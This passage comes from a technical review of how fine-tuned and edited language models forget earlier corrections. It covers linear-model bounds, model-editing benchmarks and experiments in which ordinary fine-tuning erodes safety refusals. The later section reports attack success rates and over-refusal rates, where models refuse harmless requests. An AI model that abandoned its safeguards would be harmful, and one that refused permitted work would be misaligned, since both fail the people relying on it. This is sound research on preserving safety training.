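where ‖w*‖ is the length of w* and R is the most that any task's data can stretch a vector. Their measure of forgetting is half the squared error, averaged over the tasks seen.

Because this average is over k tasks, the expected total is at most 10 × R² × ‖w*‖² for any k. If R and ‖w*‖ are both 1, the expected total is at most 10. If each task is one correction, and a correction counts as broken when its output is off by at least 0.5, then each broken correction adds at least 0.125 to the total. The expected number of broken corrections is therefore at most 80, even if a developer has made a million.

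This result is useful only under two conditions. First, the corrections must have enough in common for a short w* to satisfy them all. If a thousand corrections have inputs of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and each needs an output of 1, the squared length of w* is 1,000, and the limit is so high that it would allow every correction to fail. In fact none would fail, because inputs at right angles don't interfere, but the limit is too loose to show this. Second, the order must be random. Developers usually work on one kind of fault at a time, which is closer to the drifting sequence than to a shuffled one.

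When a model's weights don't start at zero, the relevant length in the guarantee is the distance from the initial weights to weights that satisfy every task. A pretrained model that already does most things correctly may start close to such weights, which is one reason to expect it to forget less than a network with random weights.

### What the perceptron's mistake bound covers

An older theorem about the perceptron, a linear classifier from the 1950s, seems to offer protection whatever the order of the corrections. The perceptron answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x, where w is its weight vector and x is the input. The weights start at zero and change only after a mistake. If the right answer was +1, the perceptron adds the input to the weights, and if it was −1, it subtracts the input.

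Suppose that no input is longer than R, and that some unit vector u separates the two classes with a margin of γ, so u·x is at least γ for every +1 example and at most −γ for every −1 example. Each mistake then increases w·u by at least γ and the squared length of w by at most R². After M mistakes, the length of w is at least Mγ and at most R√M, so M can't exceed (R/γ)², no matter how many examples arrive or in what order.

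The theorem limits the number of mistakes on examples as they arrive, and an example that never comes back can't add to the count. Suppose the perceptron first learns that (1, 0) should give +1, so its weights become (1, 0). It then gets (1.2, 1.6), which is x₂ doubled in length, with the right answer −1. It answers wrongly, and the update changes its weights to (−0.2, −1.6). The second answer is now right, but the output on (1, 0) is −0.2, so the first answer is wrong again. For these two examples (R/γ)² is about 11.6, so the theorem allows up to 11 mistakes. If the developer shows only the second input from then on, the count stays at two, and the answer on (1, 0) stays wrong.

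Evron and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2025 paper. Regret adds up the error on each task just before the model trains on it, while forgetting is the error of the final model on earlier tasks. A learner can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

If the developer keeps testing old examples and retrains on every failure, each failure counts as a mistake under the theorem, so (R/γ)² limits the total number of repairs, including repeats. In the example, training on (1, 0) once more changes the weights to (0.8, −1.6), which give the right answer on both inputs. The limit on repairs holds for any order of examples, but it can be very large if the margin is small.

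### The cost of perfect memory

Keeping the whole version space avoids forgetting but requires storing that set and computing with it. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) analyzed what this requires in general in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*. They define a solution set for each task, containing the weight settings that meet a chosen standard, such as an error below a threshold. They call a method optimal if, after each task in any permitted sequence, its current weights lie in the version space, which is the overlap of the solution sets for all the tasks so far.

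To define memory, Knoblauch and colleagues group together the settings that no permitted task can distinguish. A method has perfect memory if it can reconstruct, from what it has stored, at least one member of every group that past tasks have not ruled out. They prove that if each group is the exact solution set of some permitted task, every optimal method has perfect memory. A second version of the theorem allows several tasks to single out a group together, but also requires that the reconstructed set contain no setting that past tasks ruled out and never regain a setting it has lost.

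In the two-weight example, the next correction after x₁ could require any point on the line where the first weight is 1. A method that had stored only the weights (1, 0) would not have enough information to distinguish (1, −0.75), which still satisfies the first correction, from (0.64, −0.48), which does not. Storing the input x₁ and its target would be enough, because they define the whole line. This is a good argument for replay, and Knoblauch and colleagues use their theorem to explain why methods that store or regenerate old examples had been more reliable than methods that only penalize changes to the weights.

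Their second result is that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the solution sets, or their overlaps, include all polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. They prove the same for a family of shapes called tropical hypersurfaces. A method that solved an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would prove that P equals NP. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, but the question is still open.

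The evidence for this second result is weaker than the title suggests. Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate it with a linear model that must come within a fixed tolerance of every target. But those requirements are linear inequalities, so a developer who stored the examples could solve that case in polynomial time with linear programming. Hardness is more plausible for neural networks, since fitting a set of examples exactly is NP-hard even for some very small networks. But that difficulty also applies to training on all the data at once, and gradient descent often fits the data anyway. So the result doesn't show that forgetting is unavoidable in the cases developers care about.

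The complexity results of 2026 don't overturn the claim either. The new rates for Kaczmarz's method apply to random orders of linear tasks, whereas Knoblauch and colleagues require success on every permitted sequence. More generally, an NP-hard problem remains NP-hard even when someone finds a faster algorithm for it.

Some methods keep only part of the version space. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a region around the current weights in which every setting provably meets a standard on the old task. If an update takes the weights outside the region, the software moves them back to the nearest point in it. With several old tasks, it uses the overlap of their regions. Finding the largest such region exactly is intractable, so the method restricts the search to simple shapes such as boxes.

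Suppose correction 1 tolerates an error of 0.1, and the region is a box in which the first weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between −1 and 1. Correction 2 would move the weights to (0.64, −0.48), and the software would move them back to (0.9, −0.48). If training continues this way, the weights approach (0.9, −0.675), which satisfies correction 2 and keeps the output on x₁ at 0.9. If the box instead kept the second weight at or above −0.5, correction 1 would be just as safe, but the model could not fully learn correction 2.

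A Bayesian learner applies the same idea less strictly, assigning a probability to every hypothesis and adjusting it after each example instead of keeping or discarding the hypothesis. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact Bayesian updating does not forget. The paper defines forgetting as a loss of information, which excludes justified changes of belief. A Bayesian learner that allows for errors in its data could therefore still reverse an old correction if enough later examples pointed the other way.

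### Where deep networks break the assumptions

The first-order rule treats K as fixed, which is correct for a linear model. In a deep network, the gradients depend on the weights, so K changes during training, and a long round of fine-tuning can alter outputs that would not have changed under the initial K.

In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) measured how forgetting depends on how much a network's internal features change during training. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, split into sequential tasks, and controlled the amount of feature change with a setting called γ₀. Near 0 the features hardly changed, as the linear theory assumes, and at 1 they changed substantially. Forgetting stayed low for small values of γ₀ and then rose sharply. Final accuracy was highest at about 0.1, and widening the network reduced forgetting only when it also made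 the features change less. The guarantees for linear models are therefore probably too optimistic for networks that learn new features in each round.

A second assumption is that one setting of the weights satisfies every correction. This assumption may often be reasonable, because a large network can probably fit almost any set of consistent examples. But a developer sometimes reverses an earlier decision, for instance by training a model to answer questions it learned to refuse in an earlier round. Evron and colleagues note that their assumption excludes cases like this, in which forgetting the old task is beneficial.

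The linear results also assume that each round ends with an exact fit at the nearest solution. Developers often stop sooner, and the optimizers they use for language models rescale the steps for individual weights, so the final weights need not be the nearest solution even in a linear model. Finally, the regression theorems bound the average squared error, but users notice when the model's answer changes. Error size doesn't determine whether that happens, since a small error can change the answer when two options were nearly tied, and a large error can leave it unchanged when one option was far ahead.

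### Illustration: a ceiling on the number of working corrections

*This is a hypothetical calculation and does not use measured rates.*

A developer who adds one correction per round and loses 5% of the older ones each time can expect to have at most 20 working corrections. In general, if each round adds n working corrections and breaks a fraction q of the older ones, the number of working corrections, N, stops growing when the losses, q × N, equal the gains, n, so the limit is N = n/q. If each round adds 100 corrections and breaks a tenth of the older ones, the limit is 1,000. Starting from none, the developer has about 651 working corrections after 10 rounds and about 995 after 50, out of 5,000 made.

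In the linear model with random order, the expected number of badly broken corrections stays below a fixed limit, so q isn't constant. As corrections accumulate, the share that breaks tends toward zero, and there is no ceiling. In a deep network, q could rise with n, because a round with more corrections may move the weights further. Doubling the number of corrections per round would then less than double the ceiling.

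Retesting old corrections doesn't raise the maximum number that can keep working unless it also lowers q or increases the number of repairs. If the developer can make only 100 repairs a round, and repeat repairs count toward that number, the equation stays the same. Once 1,000 corrections work, each round breaks 100 of them, and the developer needs all 100 of the next round's repairs to restore them.

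## Experiments that correct one error after another

Developers usually repair a language model by training it on questions it got wrong, and a few experiments repeat this for many rounds. In *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022) started with BART-base, a small pretrained model with about 140 million weights. They fine-tuned it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and then gave it 100 batches of 64 questions each. After each batch, they fine-tuned the model on the correct answers to the questions it had gotten wrong.

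### A stream of wrong answers

The first batch contained only SQuAD questions. In each later batch, their share was 90% of what it had been in the previous one, and questions from other collections, such as trivia questions, replaced them. By the 30th batch, only about three of the 64 questions came from SQuAD. The main source of the new questions had a 50% chance of changing from one batch to the next.

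| Share answered correctly at the end | Untouched model | Fine-tuned batch by batch | Trained on all errors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from past batches | 36.1% | 77.7% | 93.8% |
| SQuAD questions | 80.3% | 66.2% | 83.8% |
| New questions kept out of the stream | 31.3% | 48.9% | 56.2% |

Fine-tuning immediately fixed about 97% of the errors in each batch. The model therefore answered nearly all of the 6,400 questions correctly at some point, either when they arrived or just after training. If it had forgotten nothing, it would have scored about 99% on past batches, but it scored 77.7%. Its score on past batches averaged 83.9% over the whole stream and was still falling when the stream ended.

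The fine-tuned model still did much better than the original on new questions, so it had learned something general from its errors while forgetting some of the individual answers.

The model trained on all the errors together shows that a network of this size can store far more of the answers. But the comparison somewhat favors joint training, because the jointly trained model had seen the answers to more of the questions in its final test. Lin and colleagues trained it on the questions the model got wrong before any fine-tuning, about 4,100 of the 6,400. The model they fine-tuned batch by batch made fewer errors as training went on, so it trained on only about 3,000.

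The 77.7% figure covers all past questions, including the 53.5% of the stream that the model answered correctly at first and never trained on. The share of corrected questions still right at the end could be anywhere from about 52%, if every later loss fell on them, to 100%, if every loss fell on the other group. The figure is therefore a good measure of general retention but a poor one of how long corrections last.

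Lin and colleagues also tried several remedies. Penalizing changes to the weights raised the final score on past batches to between 83.6% and 85.7%. Replaying randomly chosen old examples in every round raised it to 86.5%. The best version of replay first made a trial update, then replayed the stored examples on which the updated model had the largest errors. It reached 91.0% and kept the SQuAD score at 80.7%. These final scores all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 512, which suggests a test sample of 512 past questions and a margin of error of three or four points. Replay clearly helps, but the ranking of its variants may be due to chance.

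### How one correction changed an unrelated answer

Jin and Ren tested single corrections on two families of instruction-following models, BART0 and FLAN-T5. One of FLAN-T5's errors was on a multiple-choice question about which of four options is not a type of research that could be used for evaluation. The model chose "Media Release", but the answer key had "Behavior study". Many readers would think the model's answer is better, since a media release isn't research, but the effect of the training doesn't depend on whether the key is right. They fine-tuned the model until it gave the answer in the key.

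After the correction, the model wrongly answered that "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" are not duplicates. It had correctly answered "duplicates" before. This question and the corrected one have no subject matter in common, and their answers do not contradict each other.

The scores that the model gave to possible first words explain the flip. The word with the highest score wins.

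| Question | First word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (trained) | Behavior | −2.56 | −1.72 |
| Research (trained) | Media | −2.03 | −2.18 |
| Research (trained) | Not | −6.05 | −9.43 |
| Research (trained) | Duplicates | −6.24 | −10.02 |
| Losing weight (untrained) | Not | −2.30 | −2.56 |
| Losing weight (untrained) | Duplicates | −2.23 | −2.63 |

On the research question, training moved "Behavior" ahead of "Media", as intended. It also lowered the scores of "Not" and "Duplicates" by more than three points. This made no difference to the research question, because both words already had almost no chance of being chosen there. But about 8% of the shift for "Not" and 11% for "Duplicates" carried over to the question about losing weight. The kernel K measures this carry-over.

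"Duplicates" had led "Not" by only 0.07, or odds of about 52 to 48. It then fell 0.14 further than "Not" and ended 0.07 behind. A developer could not predict this reversal from reading the two questions, because it depends on a near tie in the scores and on carry-over between two inputs that look unrelated.

A single correction usually did little damage to FLAN-T5. Jin and Ren tested the model on 3,600 examples from its original tasks, about half of which it had answered correctly before the correction. The number of correct answers fell by less than 0.15%, a net loss of two or three examples. For BART0, the number fell by 8.0% on the same test.

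### What survived a sequence of corrections

Jin and Ren then fixed errors one after another in the same model and retested all the corrections at the end. Each correction had worked more than 95% of the time immediately after training. The table gives the results without replay.

| Model and training | Corrections still right at the end | Fall in score on original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BART0, 400 million weights, all trained | 90.4% | 9.3% |
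| FLAN-T5, 780 million weights, all trained | 82.6% | 3.3% |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion weights, LoRA | 78.3% | 4.4% |
| FLAN-T5, 780 million weights, LoRA | 67.4% | 5.5% |

The middle column counts only corrected questions, so unlike Lin and colleagues' score, it shows how many corrections were working at the end. Roughly a tenth to a third were not, and most of those had worked at first.

The sequences were short. The percentages for the LoRA runs on the smaller FLAN-T5 are all consistent with a test of 46 errors, 31 of which the model got right at the end. If so, at least 13 corrections worked at first and later stopped working. If every earlier correction had the same chance of surviving each round, a survival rate of about 98.4% would produce this result, and at that rate the number of working corrections could never exceed about 60. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 46 errors,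 and Jin and Ren did not run the sequence long enough to show whether the losses continue at that pace.

Replay preserved earlier corrections less well than the headline results suggest. Jin and Ren trained a small model to predict which original examples a correction would make the main model forget, and replayed those. In the LoRA runs, this cut the fall on the original tasks from 5.5% to 0.3%, but the share of corrections still right rose only from 67.4% to 73.9%, or three more out of 46. This is probably because they replayed examples from the model's original training but no earlier corrections. Lin and colleagues, whose replay worked better on past questions, also stored the earlier errors. Replaying the corrections themselves would probably help them last.

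The size of each training step also mattered. When Jin and Ren trained all the weights of the smaller FLAN-T5, raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 reduced the share of corrections still right from 82.6% to 50.7%. The score on the original tasks fell by 24.9% instead of 3.3%. The first-order rule predicts the same damage at any learning rate if the correction is the same size. But Jin and Ren took 30 steps per error at both rates, so the higher rate probably pushed each correction much further than necessary. Lowering the rate to 0.000002 reduced the damage to the original tasks further, to 1.8%, but hardly changed the number of surviving corrections. The sequences with 30 steps per error may therefore overstate what a more careful developer would lose, at least on the original tasks.

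### Editing facts one at a time

Researchers who want to change single facts often use model editing, which replaces ordinary fine-tuning with a calculated change to a few chosen weights. A well-known method, ROME, treats one of the model's weight matrices, W, as a table of associations. The matrix receives a vector k that represents a subject, such as a city, and turns it into a vector that encodes the model's information about that subject. ROME finds a vector v that would make the model output the new fact, then changes W so that it maps k to v.

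The formula for this change, which Cai and Cao (2024), in *O-EDIT*, give in full, also determines the damage to earlier edits. Let K(a, b) now be the inner product of two subject vectors, weighted so that directions common in ordinary text count less. Editing a new subject then changes the matrix's output for an old one by

change on old subject = (v − Wk) × K(old, new) / K(new, new)

This has the same form as the first-order rule for gradient training, and it is exact for a single matrix. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads each edit over several layers.

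In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, making up to 1,000 edits with ROME and up to 2,000 with MEMIT. They never edited the same subject twice. Their edits replaced the model's existing answers with less likely, counterfactual ones, which is harder than correcting a mistake.

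With both ROME and MEMIT, the model forgot earlier edits slowly at first, then suddenly lost almost all of them. This collapse came after 100 to 1,000 edits with ROME and after about 1,400 with MEMIT. After the collapse under ROME, the model could not do ordinary language tasks either. Before the collapse, the model lost about a third as many edits with MEMIT as with ROME. With plain fine-tuning of the same layer, which limited the size of each change, the model forgot faster than with either method and kept only a handful of earlier edits at any time, but it never collapsed suddenly.

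Gupta and colleagues traced ROME's collapse to individual edits. When they applied the edit that had broken the model to a fresh copy, it broke that copy too. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. The sudden phase under ROME is therefore mostly a defect of the method and is weak evidence about how models lose corrections in general. The gradual phase is more relevant. Under MEMIT, Gupta and colleagues found no single edit that could break a fresh model, and the collapse seems to come from accumulated changes.

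Cai and Cao measured the decline on Mistral-7B by making all the edits and then testing each one on the final model. They compared MEMIT with their own variant, O-Edit+, which removes the part of each update that lies along the main directions of earlier updates.

| Edits made | MEMIT, share working | MEMIT, number working | O-Edit+, share working | O-Edit+, number working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
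| 200 | 93% | 186 | 89% | 178 |
| 500 | 50% | 250 | 81% | 405 |
| 1,000 | 28% | 280 | 68% | 680 |
| 1,500 | 19% | 285 | 61% | 915 |

The number of working edits under MEMIT almost stopped growing, with the last 500 edits adding only about five. This is consistent with a ceiling on working corrections, but the scores also count edits that never took hold. After 1,500 edits, the model also gave its original answer to only 5% of unrelated questions, so it was failing in general as well as forgetting.

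Results from O-Edit+ support the idea that the angle between updates matters. O-Edit+ also changed the weights less in total, which might have explained its benefit. To test this, Cai and Cao shrank MEMIT's total change to the same size in four other ways, such as deleting random values. After 1,500 edits, only 18% to 22% of edits worked in those versions, compared with 61% for O-Edit+.

### Later methods with high scores

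Several newer editors get through far longer sequences of edits than ROME and MEMIT could before collapsing. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest results. After 20,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, using facts from a standard question collection called ZsRE, its StableEdit method scored 90.6% on the edited facts, compared with 0.1% for MEMIT and 18.5% for fine-tuning. On a different collection, StableEdit scored 81.2% after about 17,000 edits and 72.4% after 500,000, so some forgetting probably remains, but it is slow.

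The important change is a step called lifelong normalization. For each edit, the software calculates the direction in which the layer's output should move, subtracts the running average of these directions over all edits so far, and divides by their running spread. Subtracting the average removes the movement that the edits share, which would otherwise accumulate. If 10,000 updates each move the weights by 0.01 in the same direction, the total movement is 100, but if they point in unrelated directions, it is typically about 1. Ma and colleagues found that with normalization, the cosine between one update and the next stayed close to 0. Later edits even worked better when they followed earlier ones, because the running averages had become more accurate.

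In one of their experiments, removing normalization from StableEdit on Mistral-7B seems to have left the edits with hardly any effect, so the result shows a failure to learn rather than forgetting. The score on edited facts fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, which they describe as a collapse, but the untouched model also scored 39.1%, and the other scores almost exactly matched the untouched model's.

Ma and colleagues also worked in an easier setting than a developer would face. They made edits in batches of 100 and fitted all the edits in a batch together, so 20,000 edits took only 200 rounds. Their theory also assumes that every batch is a random draw from the same collection, so it has the same limitation as the random-order guarantees for linear models.

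Other recent methods prevent losses by keeping some record of earlier edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) presents *soft recursive least-squares* editing, which adapts a standard statistical technique. The technique keeps a running summary of all past examples, so each update can take them into account without storing each one. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, again in batches of 100, the first 500 edits scored 71%, better than under any of the methods compared. Larger sets that also included later edits scored up to 81%, so the oldest edits had suffered most.

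*MEMOIR* (2025) stores new facts in an added memory module and lets each edit change only a small part of it. This resembles French's activation sharpening, in which each item strongly activated only a few units. After 15,000 edits to Llama 3, 87% of answers to the edited questions were still correct, as were 78% of answers to reworded versions.

GRACE, an older method, avoids forgetting by leaving the model's weights alone and looking up a stored answer when a question closely resembles an edited one. In the same comparison, it kept 99% of 15,000 edits but answered only 28% of the reworded questions correctly. In *UniEdit* (2025), a benchmark of editing methods, GRACE likewise did hardly better than an unedited model on questions that tested whether an edit generalized.

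Changing the training material may also help. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), researchers taught a Qwen3 model new facts in five successive batches, using stories and questions that required several steps of reasoning. The model's performance on earlier batches declined only modestly, though five rounds is a short test.

Results for the same method can differ widely between studies. AlphaEdit, which keeps its updates away from directions that the model's existing knowledge depends on, scored 2% after 7,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 in the *MEMOIR* experiments. Ma and colleagues measured 86% after 20,000 ZsRE edits to the same kind of model. They also measured 0% on Mistral-7B. Batch size may account for part of the gap between the studies. A single retention figure for an editing method means little without the model and settings that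 produced it.

### What the tests reward

Most editing tests make success easier than it would be in ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models only on questions they had answered wrongly, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married. The correct answer is Horacio Coppola. The usual test supplies each correct word as the model answers, so even if the model would have begun with a different name, the test gives it "Horacio" and checks whether it continues with "Coppola". The test also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides any errors the model would have added afterward.

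Yang and colleagues let the models write their own answers and had another language model grade them. For single edits to Llama 2, success averaged 38.5% across six methods, compared with about 96% under the usual test. GRACE's success rate was 1.2%, compared with 98.3% under the usual test, mainly because the model gave the right answer and then added false information. After 1,000 sequential edits, average success was about 10%.

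Many single edits also failed this stricter test, so forgetting can't explain the whole 90% failure rate. The drop from 38.5% to about 10% is a better guide to the effect of editing in sequence, but it still combines edits that were lost with edits that failed because the model was already damaged.

Older methods also failed in other realistic tests. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025), the success of ROME and MEND, another early editor, dropped to near zero within 100 edits when the models had to write out their answers. Methods that put the new facts into the prompt still worked well. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which covers medical facts, fine-tuning with LoRA worked well for single edits, but its success was near zero after 50 to 100. AlphaEdit still had moderate success after 100.

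The 2026 scores need the same kind of check. Llama 3 already scored 36.8% on the ZsRE facts before Ma and colleagues edited the model to add them. Either the model could already answer many of them correctly or the scoring gave credit for partly right answers. In both cases, the 90.6% score overstates what the edits achieved.

A model can also retain its edits while losing other abilities. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell to the level of random guessing, while the measured success of the edits stayed at 100%. Anand also used a cautious form of LoRA on a Qwen model, which left its MMLU score unchanged. But this model became worse at choosing when to follow a passage instead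 of its own answer. When Anand gave it passages that contradicted facts the edits hadn't covered, its preference for its own answer over the passage's varied 36% less from fact to fact than before.

### Telling forgetting from failure to learn

A low score at the end of a sequence can mean that later edits erased earlier ones or that many edits never worked. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, distinguished these causes by comparing old edits with recent ones. They corrected the failures of models that accept both images and text to recognize things such as the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 4 billion weights fixed single errors at least 98% of the time. The researchers then made the edits in sequence and tested the final model on the first and last quarters of the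 sequence.

| Method | Earliest quarter right | Latest quarter right |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the link between image and language parts | 8.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 19.2% | 54.4% |
| Training the model to prefer the right answer to its old one | 16.8% | 56.8% |
| WISE, choosing between old and edited weights by text | 29.6% | 24.8% |
| WISE, choosing by image | 29.6% | 31.2% |

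All of the percentages are multiples of 0.8, which fits 25 edits from each of five random orders, so the sequences were probably 100 edits long. If so, fine-tuning lost most of the earliest corrections within 100 rounds. That is much faster than in Jin and Ren's experiments, but the tasks and training settings differed so much that the gap has no single explanation.

The gap between the two columns is good evidence of forgetting in the fine-tuned models, because the edits were applied in random order and the early ones were no harder than the late ones. But the results for the latest quarter don't show exactly how many edits the models learned initially, because more edits followed most of those too, and some of the roughly 45% that failed may have worked briefly.

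WISE keeps its edits in a second copy of some weights and has a rule for deciding when to use that copy. Its scores were low for both old and recent edits. Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that WISE wasn't forgetting and suggest that the accumulated edits interfered with one another. But the scores could look the same if WISE lost most edits within a few rounds and kept the rest, since the old and recent quarters would both be past those rounds. Testing each edit immediately after training on it, as Jin and Ren did, would distinguish these explanations.

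## Experiments in which safety training is followed by other training

Developers also use fine-tuning to correct whole classes of behavior. Pretrained language models often help with harmful requests, so developers train them to refuse. Customers may then fine-tune the models again, usually on data unrelated to safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that this can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless, and later experiments build on that finding.

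These experiments often use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, that it refuses. Other language models usually judge the responses, so both rates include some grading errors.

### Three ordinary tasks in every order

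Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, started with three released models that already refused at least some harmful requests. They gave each model three more rounds of LoRA training, one each on Python code, summaries of German texts, and science questions, with 5,000 examples per round. They tried all six orders of the rounds and tested the models on 240 harmful requests.

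| Model | Attack success rate at the start | Mean after three rounds | Range over six orders | Highest possible mean retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9–76.2% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6–52.1% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5.8–15.4% | 93% |

The last column is calculated from the first two. Llama avoided giving harmful answers to 94.2% of the requests at the start and 66.5% at the end, so it kept at most 66.5/94.2, or 71%, of its original safe responses. The percentage is lower if some requests changed from a harmful answer to a safe one.

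The attack success rate ended above its starting level in all 18 sequences. Chance is unlikely to explain the increases, because when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three random seeds, the final rates had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama. The increases also didn't require a variety of tasks, since three rounds on code alone, with a third as much data, raised the rate by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. The three models are about the same size, so the differences between them must have other causes, such as how their developers trained them to refuse.

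The final rate depended heavily on which task came last. Each figure in the next table is the average rate across the two orders that ended with that task.

| Last round | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| German summaries | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Python code | 62.5% | 22.1% |

Science questions are not necessarily the most dangerous training data. When they came first, they raised Llama's rate by less than 5 points, from 5.8% to 10.4%, while code or summaries in the same position raised it to about 30%. When they came last, they added 13 to 22 points. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the earlier rounds had already weakened many refusals enough for a small further change to reverse them.

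Some later rounds lowered the attack success rate. On Mistral, it fell from 72.9% to 57.9% when code followed science questions and summaries, and on Llama, it fell from 38.8% to 24.6% when code followed summaries and science questions. No sequence returned either model to its starting level. The models may not have started refusing again, because an answer that neither refuses nor helps also counts as safe. On a separate set of 60 harmful requests, Mistral refused 72% at the start and about 15% after the three rounds. On a larger set from the same collection, about 76% of its final answers were harmful, so roughly a tenth of its answers seem to have been neither refusals nor harmful.

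The models also refused fewer harmless requests. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that models are especially likely to mistake for harmful ones, Mistral's refusal rate fell from 13.0% to 4.0% and Llama's from 72.4% to 12.3%. Ordinary training had weakened refusals in general, though many Llama users would have welcomed fewer refusals of harmless requests.

It is less clear whether the models also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. At the start, Llama gave no harmful answer to 95.9% of the harmful requests in OR-Bench and refused 72.4% of the hard harmless ones, a gap of 23.5 points. After the three rounds, the figures were 71.4% and 12.3%, which widened the gap to 59.1 points. Mistral's gap shrank from 43.9 points to 20.2. The result for Llama also depends on which harmless requests are used. Llama initially refused only 4.8% of those in XSTest, an easier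 set, and with these in place of the hard ones, its gap shrank from 91.1 points to 67.3.

### What makes later training damaging

Outsiders can't examine the many rounds of training a released model has been through, so Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, did the safety training themselves. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on 10,000 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. They then trained it on one further task.

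The attack success rate afterward was 66.0% if the task was school mathematics, 46.4% if it was Python code, and 6.2% if it was labeling sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. How well the correction survived therefore depended heavily on the later task. The low figure for movie reviews may partly reflect the format of the model's answers, since a model that has just learned to reply with a single label may write fewer harmful answers even if it would no longer refuse.

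Alssum and colleagues tested remedies from research on forgetting. Three of them used 250 to 500 stored safety examples, equal to 5% of the new data, during the later round, and all three kept the attack success rate below 2% on every task. A penalty on changes to important weights, which needs no stored examples in the later round, left the rate at 44.8% after training on mathematics. In the question-answering experiments of Lin and colleagues, penalties had done nearly as well as simple replay, so their value seems to depend on what the developer wants to protect.

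In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual training examples that weaken earlier safety training. For each of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, they measured the size of the gradient, which is large when the desired answer differs greatly from what the model would produce. They then trained copies of two models on different selections of 3,000 examples.

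| Training examples | Attack success rate, Qwen 2.5 | Attack success rate, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

This is roughly what the first-order rule predicts, since a bigger change to the new output tends to bring a bigger change to old ones. But the total size of the steps can't be the whole explanation. Bach and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 on four tasks in sequence and found that capping the size of every gradient lowered the attack success rate, averaged over the four stages, only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Training on just the 20% of examples with gradients nearest the median lowered it to 10.2%, while training on a random 20% gave 31.1%. The model learned the tasks about as well from the median examples as from the full data. On Llama 3.1, the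 same selection lowered the rate from 44.2% to 18.3%.

The four-task sequence began with general instructions, which Bach and colleagues chose partly because such instructions reduce excessive refusals, so some of the weakening was intended.

They found that the examples with the largest gradients often had very short answers, such as labels, because the models normally write at length. This finding fits poorly with the movie-review result, where training on one-word labels left the attack success rate lowest. It fits the result for the science questions only when they came last. Developers can't yet tell from the type of task alone how much a round of training will reduce safety.

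### Safety training first or last

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared learning safety before an ordinary task with learning it afterward. They trained a pretrained Llama 2 model on three safety tasks, each paired with three tasks in science or common sense. Every task had 2,261 examples. The table gives the average number of percentage points lost on the first task of a pair after training on the second.

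| Safety task | Safety score lost when safety came first | Ordinary score lost when safety came second |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing toxic statements | 16.3 | 3.1 |
| Answering without social bias | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Responding well to criticism | 2.8 | −0.2 |

Performance on the safety task fell more in all nine pairs. This supports the hypothesis that corrections are more fragile than other learning, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The model had already learned much of its science and common sense in pretraining, so later safety training could not easily remove it. On one yes-or-no test of common sense, the model also scored only 61% immediately after training on it, 11 points above guessing, so its score had much less room to fall than on toxic statements, where it scored 91%.

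Some of the largest losses may occur because the model confuses the answer formats of different tasks. After training on the yes-or-no test, its accuracy on the toxic statements task, which also has two possible answers, was 53%, barely better than guessing. Among the safety tasks, performance fell least on responding to criticism, the only one of the six tasks that required free writing.

Ung and colleagues explain the difference between tasks by the shape of the error around the weights that training reaches. If those weights are at the bottom of a valley, a later change raises the first task's error by approximately no more than

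½ × ρ × (distance the weights move)²

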